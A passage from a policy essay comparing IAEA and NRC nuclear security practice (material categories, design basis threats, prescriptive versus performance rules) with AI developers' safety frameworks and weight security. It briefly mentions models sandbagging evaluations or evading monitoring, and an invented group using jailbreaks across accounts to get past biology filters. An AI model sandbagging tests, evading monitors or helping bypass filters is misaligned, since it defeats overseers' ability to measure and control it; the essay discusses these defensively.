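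The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 members, disputed the article in an open letter to Science. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument "unconvincing in several respects". They argue that the enrichment limit should be set by weighing proliferation risks against the benefits of peaceful uses, and that a lower limit would do real harm to nuclear technology. Kemp and colleagues, by contrast, expect only modest economic consequences for many reactor designs.

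In January 2025, Jill Hruby, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), replied in an online letter to Science, which NNSA (2025) also published. The agency was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), which one of the Science article's authors co-founded. Hruby named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors. The IAEA table uses enrichment and quantity, but leaves the form of fresh fuel to each state's discretion.

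Outsiders cannot determine how well a HALEU bomb would work, because the exact constants in the formula come from classified weapons tests. The criticism of the table is still sound, because Category II has no upper limit for HALEU, which was easier to defend when each user held only a little. If power reactors need tonnes of it, regulators will have to justify the rule again or change it. They may have some time, since the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that HALEU supply may fall short of near-term demand.

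A footnote to the IAEA's 1989 revision records that several member states wanted the table reviewed as soon as possible. Even a table of measured quantities depends on judgments about who is likely to steal the material and how they would use it, and those judgments can become outdated.

### How AI developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

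OpenAI sets these levels separately for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if, without human guidance, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

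Google DeepMind's highest tier consists of Critical Capability Levels. When it revised its framework in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these apply when a risk is significant but has not reached a critical level, and that they trigger a proportionate assessment and response. This makes the framework more like the IAEA's scheme, in which material below Category I still receives more than minimal protection.

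Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes a similar approach to weapons. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set one threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026.

All these definitions describe a result, such as a successful attack on a hardened system, and are harder to apply than a limit in kilograms. Two experts with the same scales will agree on the weight of a container of plutonium, but they could disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system has to be.

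Developers do use a measured quantity where the law requires it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet European and Californian rules. That framework uses legal thresholds for training computation to determine whether the law covers a model. OpenAI judges how dangerous a model is under its *Preparedness Framework*, which does not depend on those thresholds.

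### Thresholds without numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how precise such commitments are. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

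The review looked for a stated risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept. This could be a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage or a described scenario. A company should use its tolerance to set pairs of measurable conditions, so that if a test of the model gives a certain result, the safeguards have to reach a certain standard. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

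Unlike a nuclear operator whose plutonium exceeds 2 kg, an AI company can easily abandon a definite threshold. The review gives the example of xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's figures. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

The scores cover only what companies have published, so a developer with careful but unpublished criteria would score badly. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, the one from the Emirati company G42. The Anthropic result applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer current. The IAEA table has no figure for acceptable risk either, but regulators can apply it consistently because most of the judgment about risk went into choosing the quantities, and an inspector only has to measure.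 An AI framework that uses a term like "severe" leaves much of that judgment to whoever classifies the next model, often when the company wants to release it.

The review also found that no company had committed to a process for finding kinds of danger that its framework does not already list. The IAEA can work with a short list because few materials can sustain a nuclear explosion, but a general-purpose model might have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

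### Why tests can underestimate a model

A scale can read too high or too low, and an operator can correct the error with a known weight. Tests of an AI model are more likely to understate its ability than to overstate it. A model that develops a working exploit in a test clearly has the ability to do so, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

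The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. Testers who try five times have about a 59 percent chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of seeing only failures. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent. An attacker may be able to try thousands of times, so a small test could put the model in too low a tier.

Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that seven dealt with elicitation. The other five give readers less reason to trust a finding that a model is below a threshold. Even with better elicitation, a model might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, a risk that does not arise when weighing plutonium.

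A model's effective ability can also grow after its developer has classified it, as outsiders build better software around it. Spent reactor fuel similarly changes category as its radiation fades, but physicists can calculate when. AI developers cannot predict new tools as well, so they have more reason to set thresholds with a safety margin, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. Google DeepMind says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

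A more measurable threshold may be possible. OpenAI has proposed limits that would apply across companies and depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the website ai-today.org. Other tests would supplement perplexity, and the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. Testers could measure perplexity much more consistently than the ability to attack hardened systems. But it is a general measure, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they know about pathogens. It would probably work best as a trigger for closer testing.

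### Judging danger with the protections ignored

In both fields, evaluators first assess how much harm could occur without any protections. For sabotage, under paragraph 5.4 of the IAEA recommendations, the analyst should assume that the saboteur succeeds, "while ignoring the impact of the physical protection or mitigation measures". The operator then works out what protection the target needs. The category table applies the same approach to theft, since 2 kg of plutonium is in Category I whether it is in a vault or on a bench.

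If protections counted at this stage, the reasoning would be circular. A well-guarded store would seem to pose little danger, so the state would assign it a low category, and the operator could then remove the guards that had made it seem safe.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places an "inherent risk assessment" before its section on mitigation. OpenAI also assigns a model's level based on its abilities, and considers safeguards afterwards, when it judges whether severe harm could occur. To measure those abilities, testers need to see the model without its refusals and filters. Otherwise, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to would look the same as one that cannot.

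The IAEA's allowance for highly radioactive fuel is only a partial exception, because the radiation is a property of the material and stays with it after a theft. A filter that runs on the developer's servers does not apply to stolen weights.

### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

Tests can miss an ability, so a developer may have to choose a tier before it knows whether the model belongs there. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate software. It treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

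A year later, the company made a similar decision about Critical, its highest capability level. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evaluations had led it to believe that Astra did meet the threshold, and restrictions on release followed.

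When OpenAI published the current definitions in April 2025, a forum post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". The post also criticised the High threshold as vague and noted that this threshold required a model to automate attacks, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it could automate attacks. Astra reached the Critical level less than a year and a half after the definitions were published.

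American regulators are keeping HALEU in Category II unless someone shows that it is more dangerous, while experts consider whether large quantities belong in Category I. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, moving it to a higher tier first and gathering the remaining evidence afterwards. OpenAI's approach offers more protection if the worry proves correct, but it is more burdensome if the worry proves mistaken. OpenAI could act quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement, while changing the IAEA table requires broad support among states.

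The same freedom lets a developer change the thresholds themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August, between the two announcements about Astra, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) adds that much of the document dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were now approaching or crossing its thresholds. Developers have good reasons to revise old definitions once they can be tested against real models, as the HALEU dispute also suggests. But outsiders will struggle to tell an improved threshold from a relaxed one unless OpenAI publishes what it changed and why, and applies the old and new definitions to the same model.

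## Describing the adversary that protection must defeat

The category of a nuclear material determines how strongly a site must protect it, but guards also need to know whether to prepare for two thieves with bolt cutters or ten with explosives. A state decides which adversaries to plan for and describes them in a design basis threat. Operators design their protection against this description, and regulators use it to evaluate that protection. Where an attack would do less harm, a regulator may instead prescribe measures based on a less detailed description, called a representative threat statement.

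AI developers face a similar choice about which adversaries to defend against. A filter that stops a curious student may fail against a group that keeps trying for six months, and it does nothing against an intelligence service that steals the weights.

### How a state writes a design basis threat

Under the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), describing the adversary begins with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, the nuclear regulator and others pool what they know about possible adversaries, including those who threaten other critical infrastructure. They judge how reliable each source is and record the adversaries' motives, intentions and capabilities. They also consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because a system designed only for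 known threats may fail against later ones. The assessment does not describe specific attacks; the operator or regulator works those out later.

Paragraphs 6.9 to 6.24 of the guide then set out five tasks for turning the assessment into a design basis threat: screening, collating, adjusting for policy, tailoring and finalizing.

In screening, the authority in charge identifies targets where an attack could have consequences that the state considers unacceptable. It excludes any adversary who lacks the ability to cause them. It may also exclude a capable adversary who has neither the motive nor the intention, but the guide advises caution. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013), a working paper of the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, reports that Al Qaeda considered a nuclear reactor as a target for the attacks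 of 11 September 2001 but rejected the idea, partly because it wrongly believed that defenders would shoot down any aircraft near the plant. An adversary can correct such a mistake at any time, and its intentions can change as a result, so the authority documents its reason for each exclusion and reconsiders it when relevant new information arrives.

The authority may not exclude an adversary because a site's existing protection would defeat it. As with categorizing material, that reasoning would be circular. If the authority left out truck bombs because a site has a barrier against them, the operator could then remove the barrier. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving novices out of its threat description because its model refuses to help them. If customers later complained about the refusals, the developer would have no recorded reason to keep them.

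The authority sorts the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists and criminals, and lists the attributes of each type. These attributes have to be a combination that could realistically occur in one adversary, so the authority should not combine the largest number of attackers from one group with the heaviest weapons from another and the best-placed insider from a third.

An attacker's attributes often trade off against each other. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, gives two examples. When the NRC revised its design basis threat after 2001, its staff considered that attackers who carry more equipment move more slowly and that a larger group is more likely to be discovered. As an illustration, if each member had an independent 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, a group of five would stay hidden 77 percent of the time and a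 group of 19 only 38 percent. A description that combined every extreme would make operators pay to stop an attacker who probably does not exist, and could distract them from a less dramatic one, such as a patient, unarmed insider.

But assumptions about such trade-offs can be wrong. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the American design basis threat before 2001 assumed only three outside attackers, because intelligence agencies expected to detect any larger conspiracy. The agencies did not detect the 19 hijackers of 11 September.

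The authority considers policy factors, including cost, after the agencies have described the threat. It may then raise the assumed capabilities to allow for uncertain intelligence or to keep protection effective as the threat grows. It may lower them after weighing the cost of protection against the possible harm and the facility's benefits to society. It can also compare that cost with what society spends on protecting other dangerous materials, such as explosives and biological agents.

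Tailoring fits the description to a particular facility or activity. For a plant beside a river, the description may have to include attack by boat, and a shipment may pass through an area with a violent local group. The authority considers comments from other agencies and affected parties, which can include operators, before making the final decision on the description itself.

A representative threat statement is developed through the same steps as a design basis threat, but less rigorously and without the tailoring. The regulator uses it to decide what measures operators need, and can prescribe those measures without sharing the threat information. Operators who have to design their own protection receive the design basis threat, but must keep it confidential. The NRC, for example, publishes only a general version, which leaves out details such as the number of attackers.

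### A sample threat description for AI misuse

The appendix to the IAEA guide contains a model form for a design basis threat, with separate columns for armed and unarmed adversaries. The table below shows entries from the unarmed column and the form's general questions, filled in for an invented small group that wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon. The example is not an assessment of any real threat.

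| Entry | What the form asks for | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Theft, sabotage or both | Neither; misuse through ordinary customer accounts |
| Number | A number | Four people |
| Funding | Low or high | Low, about $50,000 |
| Insider support | Active or passive, violent or non-violent | None |
| Tactics | Stealth, force or both | Stealth, with harmless-looking questions spread over several accounts |
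| Planning skills | For example, diversions or knowledge of the site's layout | Can divide up the work; knows roughly how the developer's filters operate |
| Technical skills | For example, disabling communication lines | One member has a biology degree; none has worked with dangerous pathogens |
| Willingness to kill | Yes or no | Yes |
| Willingness to die | Yes or no | No |
| Software tools | Standard tools, malware or tools of the group's own | Standard tools and published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) |
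| Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks | Repeated attempts for six months, with new accounts when the developer closes old ones |

Most of the form transfers easily, but the first entry needs an answer other than theft or sabotage, because a customer can misuse a model without doing either. The question about whether attackers come by air, road or water has no use here. A developer would also need to add an entry for help the group could get elsewhere, such as from another company's model, because that affects how much difference the developer's own model makes.

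Giving the assumed adversary a credible combination of attributes matters even more for AI misuse than for a nuclear site. Combining the most extreme attributes tends to exaggerate the threat to a nuclear site, but it can hide part of the threat from AI misuse. For example, a group with an experienced virologist and $10 million would need the model less, so a test of how much the model helped that group could find little effect and miss a serious danger from novices.

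Persistence also changes what the safeguards have to do. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes ten attempts has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If each of the four group members makes ten attempts a day for 180 days, they make 7,200 attempts, and their chance rises above 99.9 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Still, a developer that expects this group needs to find and close suspicious accounts as well as filter individual requests.

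### Where the operator's responsibility ends

A private guard force cannot fight an army, so under paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 of the IAEA guide, the state sets a level of adversary capability above which it takes the main responsibility for protection. The design basis threat covers only adversaries below that level. The state's contingency plan covers stronger ones, although the operator may still help to resist them or limit the damage. The state has to weigh cost and the effect on operations when it sets that level.

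The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13) says that an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to protect against attacks "by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, when officials were concerned that Cuba might attack a nuclear plant in Florida. It also exempts applicants for newer types of approval, such as certification of a standard reactor design.

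The IAEA draws its boundary by an attacker's capability, whereas the American rule is worded in terms of who the attacker is. This wording is awkward for guards, because they can see what weapon an attacker carries but not who sent them. The phrase "other person" could also cover a terrorist group. The NRC did not use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, but it said that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat. According to GAO, the NRC clarified in 2007 that the rule was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, an interpretation closer to the IAEA's test of capability.

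Such a boundary protects a plant only if the state's forces can arrive in time. Kirkham and Kuperman cite an estimate by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that a police assault team would need 1.5 to 2 hours to respond fully to an attack. They also cite the Union of Concerned Scientists' projection that trained attackers inside a plant could do enough damage within minutes to cause a core meltdown. Both organisations are critics of the NRC, and response times differ between sites, but the estimates are far enough apart to suggest a serious gap. Kirkham and Kuperman argue that where an operator cannot afford or legally provide enough protection, the government should supply the rest instead of assuming a weaker attacker.

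Attacks by aircraft show how a state and an operator can share responsibility for one threat. The NRC leaves them out of the design basis threat because private guards cannot possess fighter aircraft or surface-to-air missiles. It still requires plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, and designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an aircraft impact. Kirkham and Kuperman call this inconsistent, since a threat credible enough to affect new designs should also count for existing plants. Their objection is only partly convincing, because the IAEA guide allows a state to assume a stronger adversary for new facilities, where building protection in can be cheaper than adding it later. It also makes sense for the air force to intercept an aircraft and the operator to limit the damage. But neither point establishes that existing plants are safe enough.

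### Whether cost and industry influence weaken the description

The NRC's April 2003 revision of its design basis threat provides the strongest evidence about the influence of cost. GAO examined how the agency decided on the changes. The NRC's threat assessment staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, federal agencies and state governments in January 2003, and kept analysing intelligence while the comments came in.

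The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. NEI also argued that some of the proposed weapons would indicate an enemy of the United States, which plants do not have to defend against. The staff then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size NEI had proposed and dropped several weapons. They kept the violent insider, although NEI estimated that defending against one would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for additional personnel.

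The NRC's commissioners, who have the final say, removed two more weapons that their staff had recommended including. Kirkham and Kuperman identify these as rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre sniper rifles. GAO thought there was strong intelligence for including both, since one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also lowered the weight that each attacker was assumed to be able to carry, and allowed plants to treat a violent insider as less likely if they ran a programme of background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

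GAO found that the process created the appearance of industry influence, because the staff adopted changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result. It accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for a private force, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria. Kirkham and Kuperman go further, arguing that pressure to limit costs probably explains inconsistencies in the NRC's position, including its treatment of aircraft.

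The NRC replied that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. For example, the staff said that terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the first draft. The agency had asked for comments during the analysis to save time after the 2001 attacks, and said it had since returned to analysing the threat before asking for comments. It opposed detailed criteria because they could restrict the commissioners' judgment, and it said the commissioners' voting records already explained the decisions. GAO answered that the commissioners had relied on different reasons in those records.

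The NRC later had other branches evaluate industry comments, and GAO lists its recommendations as implemented. For the recommendation on criteria, GAO cites the 2007 rule and its explanation of who counts as an enemy of the United States. This explanation clarifies one boundary, but operators and citizens cannot learn from it how commissioners weigh the cost of a defence against the chance of an attack.

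Because the details are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the draft or the final version described the threat better. The industry did not get everything it wanted, and by NEI's count it spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements after the 2001 attacks. The main weakness was that the NRC mixed the question of whether terrorists were likely to use a weapon with the question of whether defending against it cost too much. If a weapon is removed from the list, readers need to know which reason applied. In the IAEA's sequence, the authority describes the threat before adjusting it for policy, which makes it easier to keep the two questions separate.

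Different authorities can also require defense against different adversaries for the same material. In *GAO Report*, POGO objects that two fuel plants regulated by the NRC, which together may store 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, had to defend against about half as many attackers as Department of Energy weapons sites with the same kind of material. The NRC does assume a stronger adversary for theft than for sabotage, partly because a thief has to escape with the material while a suicidal saboteur only has to get in. That can justify different requirements for a power plant and a fuel plant, but it does not explain different requirements for two sites that hold the same material. Kirkham and Kuperman recommend one design basis threat for all facilities where an attack could be catastrophic, with government help for operators who cannot meet it.

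### The adversaries that AI frameworks name

AI developers usually write their own descriptions of the adversaries they must protect against, as they do the rest of their frameworks, even though they also pay for the protection. The descriptions cover two groups of people, those who might do harm with a model's help and those who might steal its weights.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical misuse if it can help "novice" actors, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. A model can reach the Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a lower threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Google DeepMind's framework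 refers to actors with low to medium resources.

These descriptions help a developer decide which tier a model belongs in, but they are less useful for designing its safeguards. A model may reach High because it can help a novice, but an expert may then try to misuse it too, or a skilled jailbreaker may sell the novice a working method. The descriptions also give little detail about how many people are involved, how much money they have or how long they will keep trying. Nuclear regulators keep more detailed versions unpublished, and developers may do the same.

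Anthropic was more specific about which thieves its security had to stop. The standard in version 2.2 of its policy covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most insiders, as well as state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target the company with novel attacks, insiders working for such states, and "sophisticated insiders" with persistent access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic added this last exclusion about a week before it first applied the standard to a released model. Version 3 has since replaced this text.

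The exclusion may have been reasonable, because someone who needs daily access to the weights is expensive to guard against. But it is unclear whether the company excluded such an insider as unlikely or as too hard to stop, and the same doubt applies to the weapons that the NRC removed. The reason would be clearer if an outside authority assessed the threat first. One advantage of Anthropic's approach over nuclear practice was that outsiders could see the exclusion and criticise it.

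The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for something closer to a design basis threat. It asks developers to name the threat actors that their security should stop. The list must include insiders, outside groups that are not states, and any other actors the developer expects. The developer still writes the description, but officials can judge the developer's security against a stated target.

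If the adversary is the model itself, the developer can test its abilities directly, which no nuclear authority can do with its adversaries. The developer can measure how well the model finds software flaws or evades monitoring, and record the results in a form like the IAEA's. Because such tests can understate a model's ability, the developer would still need a safety margin, much as a state assumes a stronger attacker when its intelligence about attackers is poor.

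### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gives the most detailed public description of potential thieves. It defines five operational capacity levels based on the resources behind an operation to steal the weights.

| Level | Typical operation | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
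| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

RAND matches these attackers to the five security levels that developers and the draft SL5 standard use. Each level of attacker combines staff, time, money and existing tools in amounts that could plausibly occur together, as the IAEA recommends. The scale classifies operations by capability, so a state that makes only a modest effort can fall below level 5. However, RAND designed the scale for theft, and it does not describe customers who misuse a model through its ordinary interface.

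In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet withstand a level 5 operation and that defending against one would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for this level of attack, but it leaves most of the defense to the developer. In nuclear practice, the state would have to decide which part of this threat to handle itself.

Section 50.13's exemption for hostile states would suit AI policy poorly. The risk of war discourages a state from sending soldiers against a nuclear plant, but copying weights through a network is espionage, which governments do routinely and can often deny. The exemption would therefore remove the most capable likely thieves from the developer's threat description. It could work only if a government agency took over a defined part of the defence, such as vetting employees with access to the weights,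 and had the access and staff to do so.

### How often to review the threat

The IAEA guide gives every 12 to 18 months as an example of how often states might review their threat assessments and design basis threats. A review may not lead to any changes. The NRC reviews the threat twice a year, but GAO counted only two revisions of the NRC's design basis threat between the late 1970s and 2006. One followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year, and the other followed the attacks of 2001.

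Some measures of AI capability change much faster. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in 12 months and about 23-fold in 18.

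An AI model can supply some of the skills in the IAEA's form, such as planning or writing new software tools, so a description of a low-skilled group could become outdated between two annual reviews. This problem affects nuclear sites as well as AI developers, since attackers of either may use AI. Still, an eightfold increase in task length does not make an attacker eight times as dangerous, because the attacker may lack money, laboratory skills or access to a building.

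Reviewing more often would help only if operators could change their protection more quickly. The NRC issued its revised design basis threat in April 2003 and gave plants until 29 October 2004, about 18 months, to put their new security plans into effect. It also wanted a period without major rule changes so that sites could adjust. Developers can tighten a software filter much faster, but building a new secure data centre takes longer. If protection is slow to change, they would have to design it against the attacker they expect when it is finished.

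The IAEA's approach combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events anywhere in the world or by changes at a facility, such as a switch to more highly enriched uranium. For an AI developer, comparable triggers could include a more capable model, a new jailbreak that works across several models, or the release of model weights that give attackers better tools. A review before each major release would probably suit AI better than an annual one, with further reviews when outsiders develop new attack methods between releases.

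Some threats emerge too quickly for even an unscheduled review. For these, the guide suggests that the state and operators agree in advance on elevated threat levels, each with a list of extra measures that operators have to apply. At one level, a site might add patrols and search every vehicle, and at a higher one it might stop deliveries and close to visitors. When intelligence points to a new danger, the authorities raise the level and operators apply the measures at once, while experts decide whether the design basis threat needs to change.

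A developer could prepare in the same way. After a credible warning of weight theft, it might lower the limit on outgoing data and suspend remote access for most staff. If it had evidence that a group had bypassed the biological filters, it might restrict detailed biology answers to verified customers. Deciding on these measures beforehand would save time and reduce the temptation to choose weaker ones when customers and revenue are at stake. Someone would still have to decide when to raise the level. In the nuclear system, that can be an authority with access to secret intelligence and no product to sell. A developer would need a government to share such warnings, as the guide expects national authorities to do with nuclear operators.

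## Choosing between prescribed measures and required results

Once a regulator knows which adversary to expect, it has to tell operators what to do about it. If the expected thief carries power tools, the regulator can set a prescriptive requirement, such as ordering every operator to install a vault door of a certain thickness. It can instead set a performance-based requirement, such as ensuring that guards arrive before the thief gets the material out, and let each operator decide how to meet it. A state can also combine the two.

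AI developers make the same choice when they write safeguards into their frameworks. "Encrypt the model weights" prescribes a measure, while "prevent a criminal group from stealing the weights" requires a result. Most current frameworks require results but omit much of the detail an outsider would need to test whether a developer has achieved them.

### Who designs the protection

Under the prescriptive approach, the regulator does most of the design work. According to paragraphs 7.5 and 7.6 of the IAEA's guide on threat descriptions, the regulator takes a representative threat statement, works out credible attack scenarios, and designs measures for each category of material and type of facility. It considers the measures in IAEA publications and adds others if those are not enough against this threat. It then writes the measures into regulations, and operators install them.

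Under the performance-based approach described in paragraphs 7.2 and 7.3, the regulator gives the design basis threat to the operators. Each operator works with the regulator to define attack scenarios for its own site, designs a system to defeat them and describes that system in a security plan. The regulator evaluates whether the design would work. The operator can run the facility once the regulator approves the plan.

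| | Prescriptive approach | Performance-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the threat description | The regulator and other authorities | The regulator and the operator |
| Who writes the attack scenarios | The regulator | The operator, with the regulator |
| Who designs the protection | The regulator | The operator |
| What the regulator checks | Whether each required measure is in place and works | Whether the whole system would defeat the adversary |
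| Who answers for a gap in the design | Mainly the state | Mainly the operator |

According to the IAEA's 2018 guide on physical protection, an operator under the prescriptive approach has to keep each measure working but does not have to ensure that the measures are sufficient. If thieves cut through a vault door that meets the regulations, the regulator is responsible for having required an inadequate door. This fits awkwardly with the principle that the operator has prime responsibility for protection, because an operator that only follows a list has little reason to look for attacks the list does not cover.

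Under the performance-based approach, an operator can make up for weakness in one measure with strength in another. Suppose guards at one site need 3 minutes to arrive and the barriers hold intruders for 5, while guards at another site need 12 minutes and the barriers hold for 15. Guards at both sites arrive in time to stop the theft. A rule that prescribed 10 minutes of barriers everywhere would make the first site pay for barriers it does not need and would allow the second site to have barriers that fail two minutes before its guards arrive.

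The state has to define what counts as stopping an attack. The 2018 guide describes three goals for the response force. In denial of access, the force keeps adversaries out of the target area. In denial of task, it stops them before they finish what they came to do. In containment, which helps against theft but not sabotage, it keeps them from taking material beyond a certain point, such as the site boundary.

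A developer protecting model weights could aim to keep attackers off the servers that hold the weights, interrupt them while they copy, or prevent a complete copy from leaving the network. These goals call for different measures, so a requirement to "secure the weights" is incomplete until somebody chooses among the goals.

### The measures that accumulate by category

Paragraphs 4.13 to 4.49 of the IAEA's 2011 recommendations are the closest thing to an international list of prescribed measures against theft. The measures are cumulative, so an operator with Category I material also applies those for Categories II and III.

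| Category | Where the operator keeps the material | Main measures at this level |
|---|---|---|
| III | A limited access area | Detection of intruders; guards or other forces able to respond; protection of keys and access lists against tampering |
| II | A protected area inside the limited access area | A barrier with sensors and a means of checking alarms; few entrances; searches of people, vehicles and packages; a permanently staffed alarm station; guards around the clock |
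| I | An inner area inside the protected area | A locked and alarmed strong room; constant surveillance of anyone inside, for example by a two-person rule; vehicle barriers; ideally a single entrance |

The additions follow from what a thief could gain. For Category III, the operator mainly needs to control entry and detect break-ins. For Category II, it also needs people watching the alarms at all times, and the recommendations include backup power and protection against tampering so that the alarm station keeps working during an attack. For Category I, the operator also has to assume that a trusted employee may be the thief, and a second person in the room makes it harder to take material unnoticed.

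Some of these measures, such as a strong room or a second person, are easy to check. Other paragraphs specify a result, enough delay for the guards to respond in time. An inspector can see whether two people are in the vault but cannot tell whether the walls are thick enough without knowing what tools a thief would have and how far away the guards are. Revision 5 put more emphasis on performance-based requirements and testing than earlier revisions had.

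One issue in the current revision is how much detail the text should include. NTI wants the new recommendations to define what effective protection should achieve, with enough detail for regulators and visiting experts to interpret them consistently. It would leave technical methods and procedures to the lower-tier guides, which the IAEA can update faster. NTI still accepts some fixed rules. It credits Belgium with strengthening its defences after an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in 2014, partly by requiring two-person and three-person rules in more places. Such rules suit the insider problem because they work without anyone having to predict which employee will become a threat.

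A developer could build up its measures in the same way. It might keep every model's weights on servers with controlled access, add round-the-clock monitoring by a security team once a model crosses a capability threshold, and move the most dangerous models to an isolated network where at least two people must be present for any work on the weights. Because the lower measures stay in place, the developer could move a model up a tier without redesigning its security, which would save time if a test showed the model to be more capable than expected.

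### Which tiers need a design basis threat

Under paragraph 3.37 of the recommendations, a state should base its requirements on a design basis threat for theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. For other material and facilities, the state decides whether a simpler description of the threat is enough.

A state that uses a design basis threat can still prescribe specific measures instead of setting performance-based requirements. Paragraph 3.59 of the IAEA's 2018 guide allows this even for a plutonium store, as long as the regulator derives the measures from the design basis threat. At the top tier, the IAEA insists on a careful description of the adversary, regardless of who designs the protection.

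Category II falls in between. The IAEA recommends performance tests for sites with Category I or Category II material, and for sites where sabotage could have severe consequences. The operator of a Category II site should therefore test its protection, but may do so against a general threat assessment.

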